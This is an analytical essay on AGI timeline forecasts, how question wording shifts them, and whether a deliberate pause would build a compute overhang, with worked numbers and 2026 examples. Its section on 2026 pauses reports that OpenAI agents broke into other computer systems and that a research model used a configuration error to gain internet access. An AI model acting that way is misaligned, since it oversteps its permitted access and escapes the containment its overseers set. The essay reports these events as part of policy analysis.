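A slowdown would also be evidence about how hard AGI is. If investors stop increasing budgets because AI has disappointed them, AGI was probably further away than people had hoped. This effect could be large, but a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* sets it aside when estimating how far AI progress lags behind compute.

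Suppose a forecaster initially thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with an 18 percent chance of arriving per tenfold increase, or hard, with a 2 percent chance. The average is again 10 percent. After four fast years without AGI, the forecaster should lower the chance that it is easy from 50 to 32 percent. The chance of AGI over the next ten years is then 31 percent if only hardware slows and 17 percent if algorithms slow too, compared with 48 and 25 percent in the original model.

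This supports "much later", but for a different reason. Part of the drop would happen even if compute kept growing quickly, because four years of fast growth have failed to produce AGI. The cause of the slowdown also matters. If a war over Taiwan destroyed chip factories in 2028, compute growth would collapse, and the collapse would not be evidence of how hard AGI is. Progress might resume quickly once the factories were rebuilt, but it might not if the slowdown came from a loss of confidence.

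AI's contribution to research could cancel the drop, since a lasting doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress would make up for the hardware slowdown. Todd describes this as a race in which progress slows unless AI becomes useful enough to pay for its own expansion and do its own research before money and researchers run short.

### What forecasters currently expect

The forecasts below have very different dates, partly because they predict different things.

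| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
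| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median of 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

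In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median earlier from late 2029, and Lifland moved his earlier from early 2032. Both did so because METR's newer measurements showed time horizons doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one.

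In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and added two ways to estimate them. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

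Methods based on revenue, uplift and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the settings for every method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views.

Halstead's forecast shows the pattern that Aschenbrenner and Todd describe. It implies that an Automated Coder has about a 24 percent chance of arriving in each year up to January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the chance falls to about 13 percent a year until 2035. The chance could fall because he expects compute to slow sharply, or because a few years without an Automated Coder would suggest that it is hard to build. In an answer to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project confirmed that slower growth is part of the reason. Compute and research staff grow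 more slowly in the later years of its model, which spreads the remaining probability over a longer period.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much later date, and its headline figure of 2050 needs care. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median of 2050 applies only if that happens. Taken together, the two answers suggest about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is later still. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly.)

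The panel also disagrees widely about nearer milestones, and a single median doesn't show most of that disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only about 30 percent.

On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to define AGI by specific tests so that someone can eventually judge the answer. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The forecast dates for the two Metaculus questions in the table are four years apart, although both questions have "general" in the name.

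### How the wording changes the date

Some of the largest differences come from the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to the second question, which covers economic deployment as well as ability. Deployment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because machines that outperform people at every task should be able to automate most jobs in much less than seven decades. Respondents apparently imagine something different when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

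Even specialists struggle to keep the definitions apart. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. They say language models did most of the drafting. They also report that changing how a question is framed, without changing the definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

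"AGI" covers several thresholds that AI could reach in different decades. Todd says AI in 2025 already reasoned better than almost everyone when given an hour, but AI that could cheaply do almost all remote work might take much longer. Another group of researchers compared AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Someone using that scale could expect AGI soon, while someone waiting for AI to change the economy could reasonably expect decades of delay, since American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began adopting electricity. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

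Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier publications had implied that the forecasts allowed for other delays, though some of the forecasters hadn't included any. A government slowdown would make the real dates later without making the forecasts wrong. Todd mentions another possible delay, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which Metaculus forecasters in February 2025 gave a 25 percent chance of happening before 2030. Surveys about when AGI will actually arrive should therefore give later dates than forecasts that assume no such delays, even if everyone agrees about the technology.

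A median is an especially poor summary for someone who expects AGI either soon or much later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 45 percent chance of arriving from 2027 to 2031, a 10 percent chance from 2032 to 2041, and a 45 percent chance of arriving later or never. The median is the end of 2036, but the forecaster gives each year in that decade only a 1 percent chance. Similarly, if half of a group's members expect AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2060, the group's median may fall in a decade that nobody considers likely. Aschenbrenner makes a related distinction, accepting that reasonable people can disagree about the median year but arguing that the single most likely year should be late in this decade.

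### Does anyone ask about the order?

The table has no question about whether AGI will arrive before growth in compute slows, and we can't infer this from the answers because they give no date for the slowdown. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 might think that growth in compute will slow in 2030, or that compute will keep growing quickly for decades and AGI is very hard.

The closest question is *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* (2025), which a user called Haiku posted on Metaculus. In late 2025, 13 forecasters together gave it a 5 percent chance. This suggests they doubt there is a large algorithmic overhang of the kind Byrnes describes, in which a gaming card would be enough.

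Their answer seems inconsistent with Metaculus's date of 2032 for the first general AI system. If AGI arrived in 2032 and the compute needed to reproduce it then fell threefold a year, the requirement would be about 6,500 times lower by 2040. A training run that cost $10 billion in 2032 would then cost about $1.5 million, even without cheaper chips. That might still not count as cheap and accessible, and different people answered the two questions, so the 5 percent is weak evidence. It also doesn't show whether the largest training runs would still be growing quickly when AGI arrived.

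Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their predicted dates would change if investment changed. Researchers could ask each forecaster for the chance of AGI by 2040 if the largest training runs keep growing at least threefold a year, and then for the chance if growth falls below 1.5-fold a year in 2030. The difference between the two answers would show how much that person thinks AGI depends on compute. To learn whether forecasters expect AGI before compute growth slows, researchers could ask directly whether the largest training runs will still be growing at least threefold a year when AGI arrives.

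## Would a deliberate slowdown build up a larger overhang?

Governments or companies could also decide to slow AI down before chips or text run short. Some people who take AI's risks seriously oppose this because it could enlarge the overhang. If developers stop training larger models for a few years while chips keep getting cheaper and more numerous, the first training run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. Several years of progress might then happen within months, and nobody would have experience with the models in between.

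Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of this argument in February 2023 to explain why he would prefer AGI to come soon. In a passage that readers discuss in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that shorter timelines seemed likelier to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". (Takeoff here is the climb from the first AGI to much stronger systems.)

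One reader found Altman's claim puzzling because companies in 2023 could still have spent far more on training than they did, so an AGI that arrived soon would leave plenty of room to scale up. Another replied that Altman was probably thinking about what happens if people put off the work. After a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this but pointed out that "ten years away" can mean ten years of steady work, or ten years without research followed by quick success. Unused hardware builds up only in the second case. On this reading, Altman's sentence is a reasonable argument against stopping and restarting, but gives little reason to think steady work is safer if it succeeds in 2030 than in 2040.

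Altman's later attempt to raise money for chip factories, reportedly as much as $7 trillion, made some people doubt that he meant what he said in his 2023 statement, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts the two. In the comments, one defender says that only idle chips are dangerous, because developers who immediately put new chips to work learn from each step. A reply says that a busy chip can still be switched to a much better algorithm if somebody discovers one. Altman has not opposed every form of slowdown. The 2023 statement also says the most advanced projects may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute. According to Forkast, he said in July 2026 that OpenAI might need to pace its development.

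### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose the largest training run has been using four times as much compute each year and algorithms have been getting three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Without a pause, effective compute would be 144 times larger after two years. Suppose instead that developers stop training larger models for those two years, while the world's chip capacity keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. A laboratory that keeps its share of the chips could then resume with a run 6.8 times larger than its last one. Better algorithms might multiply the effective compute of that run by another factor of nine.

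If J is the jump in effective compute at the end of the pause, and growth then returns to twelvefold a year, the laboratory stays behind the path it would have followed by

ln(144/J) / ln 12

years. The table compares this with cases in which the pause also holds back research or chip sales. Halving algorithmic progress means that algorithms improve threefold in two years instead of ninefold.

| During the two years | Growth in chips | Gain from algorithms | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
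|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve as before | 6.8x | 9x | 61x | 4 months |
| Chips grow as before, algorithmic progress halves | 6.8x | 3x | 20x | 9 months |
| Chip sales stay flat, algorithmic progress halves | 2.2x | 3x | 7x | 15 months |
| Chip sales stop, algorithmic progress halves | None | 3x | 3x | 19 months |

If demand fell so far that chip sales and research both stopped, there would be no jump, and the delay would last the full two years. But if demand fell only enough to stop sales from growing, there would still be a good deal of overhang. When capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips from the past year make up 62 percent of the total, so two more years of the same sales would more than double total capacity.

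In every row, the laboratory ends up behind where it would have been without the pause. The pause can still do harm by shortening the time people have with models that are stronger than today's but not yet dangerous. Suppose dangerous capabilities need 100 times today's effective compute. Without a pause, developers reach that level after 22 months, and safety researchers can study improving models throughout. In the first row, developers reach it after 26 months, but all the improvement happens in the last two and a half months. With flat chip sales and slower research, they reach it after 37 months, and models improve during 13 of those months.

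Which of these is safest depends on how much researchers can learn only from stronger models. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz say that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, which would count against the first row. Someone who thinks today's models are good enough for most safety research would choose the two years.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates a much larger jump. The commenter imagines a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, so that a dollar buys 64 times as much computing. Equal gains from algorithms bring the total to 4,096-fold, and budgets that double each year bring it to about 32,000-fold. The hardware figure is far too high for AI chips, whose computing per dollar has been growing about 30 percent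 a year. At that rate, with algorithms improving threefold a year and the same budgets, the jump would be about 475-fold, compared with 1,728-fold over three years without a pause.

### Would the chips keep coming?

The essay this commenter was answering argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that improves AI. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, labs would build less supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. The essay cites the chip shortage of 2023, when suppliers were cautious even in a boom, and predicts that they would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying.

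Commenters replied that chipmakers also sell to people who play games, run existing models or build robots. They added that most research and development budgets are committed years ahead, and that a pause might have to last five years or more before it discouraged students. The 2026 market supports the first point, since most of the demand behind that year's shortage came from running models, not training them. A ban on larger training runs would leave those customers in place, though they might buy less as the models aged. A ban that also covered deployment would reduce chip sales much more. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause that covers only larger training runs, which is also the kind governments are most likely to agree on.

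Even if a laboratory has the chips, it might not be able to use them all at once. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In one, a laboratory that resumes after a pause catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues from where it stopped and grows at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind. He expects the actual outcome to fall between the two, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the same team did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help write code, and a paused laboratory misses these benefits.

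A single frontier training run also takes months. According to the essay on overhang risk, developers would lose little time with intermediate models unless they could use up the overhang in well under a year, because the people who most value that time usually expect the final stage to last only a couple of years anyway. This seems right for 20-fold or 60-fold jumps, which would probably take more than one run. Developers could easily make a threefold jump all at once, but a jump that small isn't very alarming.

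The jump also depends on the restriction ending suddenly. If a ceiling on training compute rises a little every year, developers can start using the accumulated hardware gradually. Stein-Perlman recommends that anyone proposing a ceiling also plan for what comes after it.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and concluded that there are no such examples. He looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and progress then caught up quickly because the technology's inputs had improved in the meantime.

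The closest case is the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. During and after the Second World War, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause.

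The pause in optical cable progress had a technical cause, though it looks even more like an overhang on a graph. One new generation of cable needed three changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever a new design replaced one that had reached its limits. American Prohibition is a better parallel to a ban. Industry improved a great deal between 1920 and 1933, yet Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger found no usable data on production costs. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper to build, but nobody expects them to become a million times cheaper, as they would if the trend of the 1960s were extended to the present.

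Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift bans completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. They resumed after the 1975 Asilomar conference, but under strict guidelines. Investors and skilled staff also leave a field once a government has banned it. He concludes that AI progress would probably resume at its old pace or more slowly.

In a comment to AI Impacts, a reader objects that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record fits this objection fairly well. Record-setting cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record stood still, and the record rose quickly once drivers could buy them. It is also the only case Heninger found where faster growth followed a pause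 with an outside cause. Most of the technologies he graphed never had a pause of the right kind, so they can't show what would follow one.

Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed the Washington naval treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars, as an example of overhang. Aircraft kept improving under the treaty, and the United States then built carriers quickly. By one commenter's count, its carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the war. Heninger found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. A naval historian in the same discussion raised the more damaging objection that a country at war with Japan would have built many ships with or without a treaty.

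### Cheaper hardware and smaller developers

A pause might also let more people build dangerous AI, even if there is no jump when it ends. Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today and everyone agrees not to train it. If computing per dollar grows 30 percent a year, the system would still cost about $73 million after ten years, which few groups could spend in secret. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the cost falls to about $1 million in five years and $1,200 in ten. Better algorithms are therefore the larger part of the problem, and a pause on chips alone would not solve it. Algorithms might not keep improving threefold a year for ten years without larger training runs, but even if they improved threefold every two years, the system would cost only about $300,000 after ten.

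Costs would fall without a pause too, but the largest developers would by then have much stronger systems, which others could use for defence. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* worries that after a decade with training runs capped at 10^26 FLOP, a rogue developer could easily build something far more powerful than anyone else had. A cap also gets harder to enforce as total compute grows, because many more organisations can reach the limit.

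PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, argues in *Mitigating pause failures* that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the chip supply to keep hardware from uncooperative states, and that tracking GPU sales would expose some secret projects. It expects non-state groups to need at least ten more years than the big companies, and would also pause hardware research. Ten years is plausible if research on algorithms slows sharply, but too optimistic if laboratories keep publishing better methods. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a stricter plan from MIRI, in which governments would track chip shipments, gather compute into a few registered data centres and inspect them.

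Trained models can spread much faster than the ability to train them. One of Stein-Perlman's readers guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but needs only about eight to run. If somebody steals or publishes such a model, a limit on training doesn't stop people from running it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's halts in 2026 are a small real-world test of a deliberate slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February.

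On 20 July, after learning that its agents had broken into other computer systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held the largest run until 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says some smaller runs were still on hold in September.

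The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply at first. On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions that applied only to Astra, its most advanced model, and this time researchers mostly moved the chips to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that Astra-class models used 59.2 percent fewer GPUs in the following week, while other models used 17.2 percent more, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. A company that restricts one model may therefore keep buying chips and improving its methods, as in the first row of the table, and it can move the chips back later.

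A second halt followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

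Chip deliveries, including Broadcom's, kept growing in the meantime, and OpenAI mentioned no cut in data-centre construction in its posts about the halts. This is weak evidence of how chipmakers would respond to a long pause, because a two-week halt is too short to make companies cancel data centres. OpenAI reported no jump in capability in its statements about the restarts, but one would have been hard to see. If its compute was growing threefold a year, it grew by about 4 percent in two weeks and about 12 percent over the whole period from 20 July to 28 August.

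The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If everything a laboratory ran needed that much extra compute, the increase would cancel about two months of threefold annual growth, more than the hardware gained during either halt. This fits Heninger's expectation that restrictions outlast the pause that introduced them.

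In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace its development and gain an extra year or two. That would give chipmakers time to change their plans, so it would test the argument properly. If developers stopped training larger models, each year of the pause would give them another year with present models. Delaying dangerous capabilities by a full year would take more than a year's pause. In the earlier example, where those capabilities require 100 times today's effective compute, a pause of about 20 months would be enough if chip sales stayed flat and algorithmic progress halved. If chips and algorithms kept improving as before, the pause would have to last about 34 months, and developers could train a dangerous system as soon as it ended.
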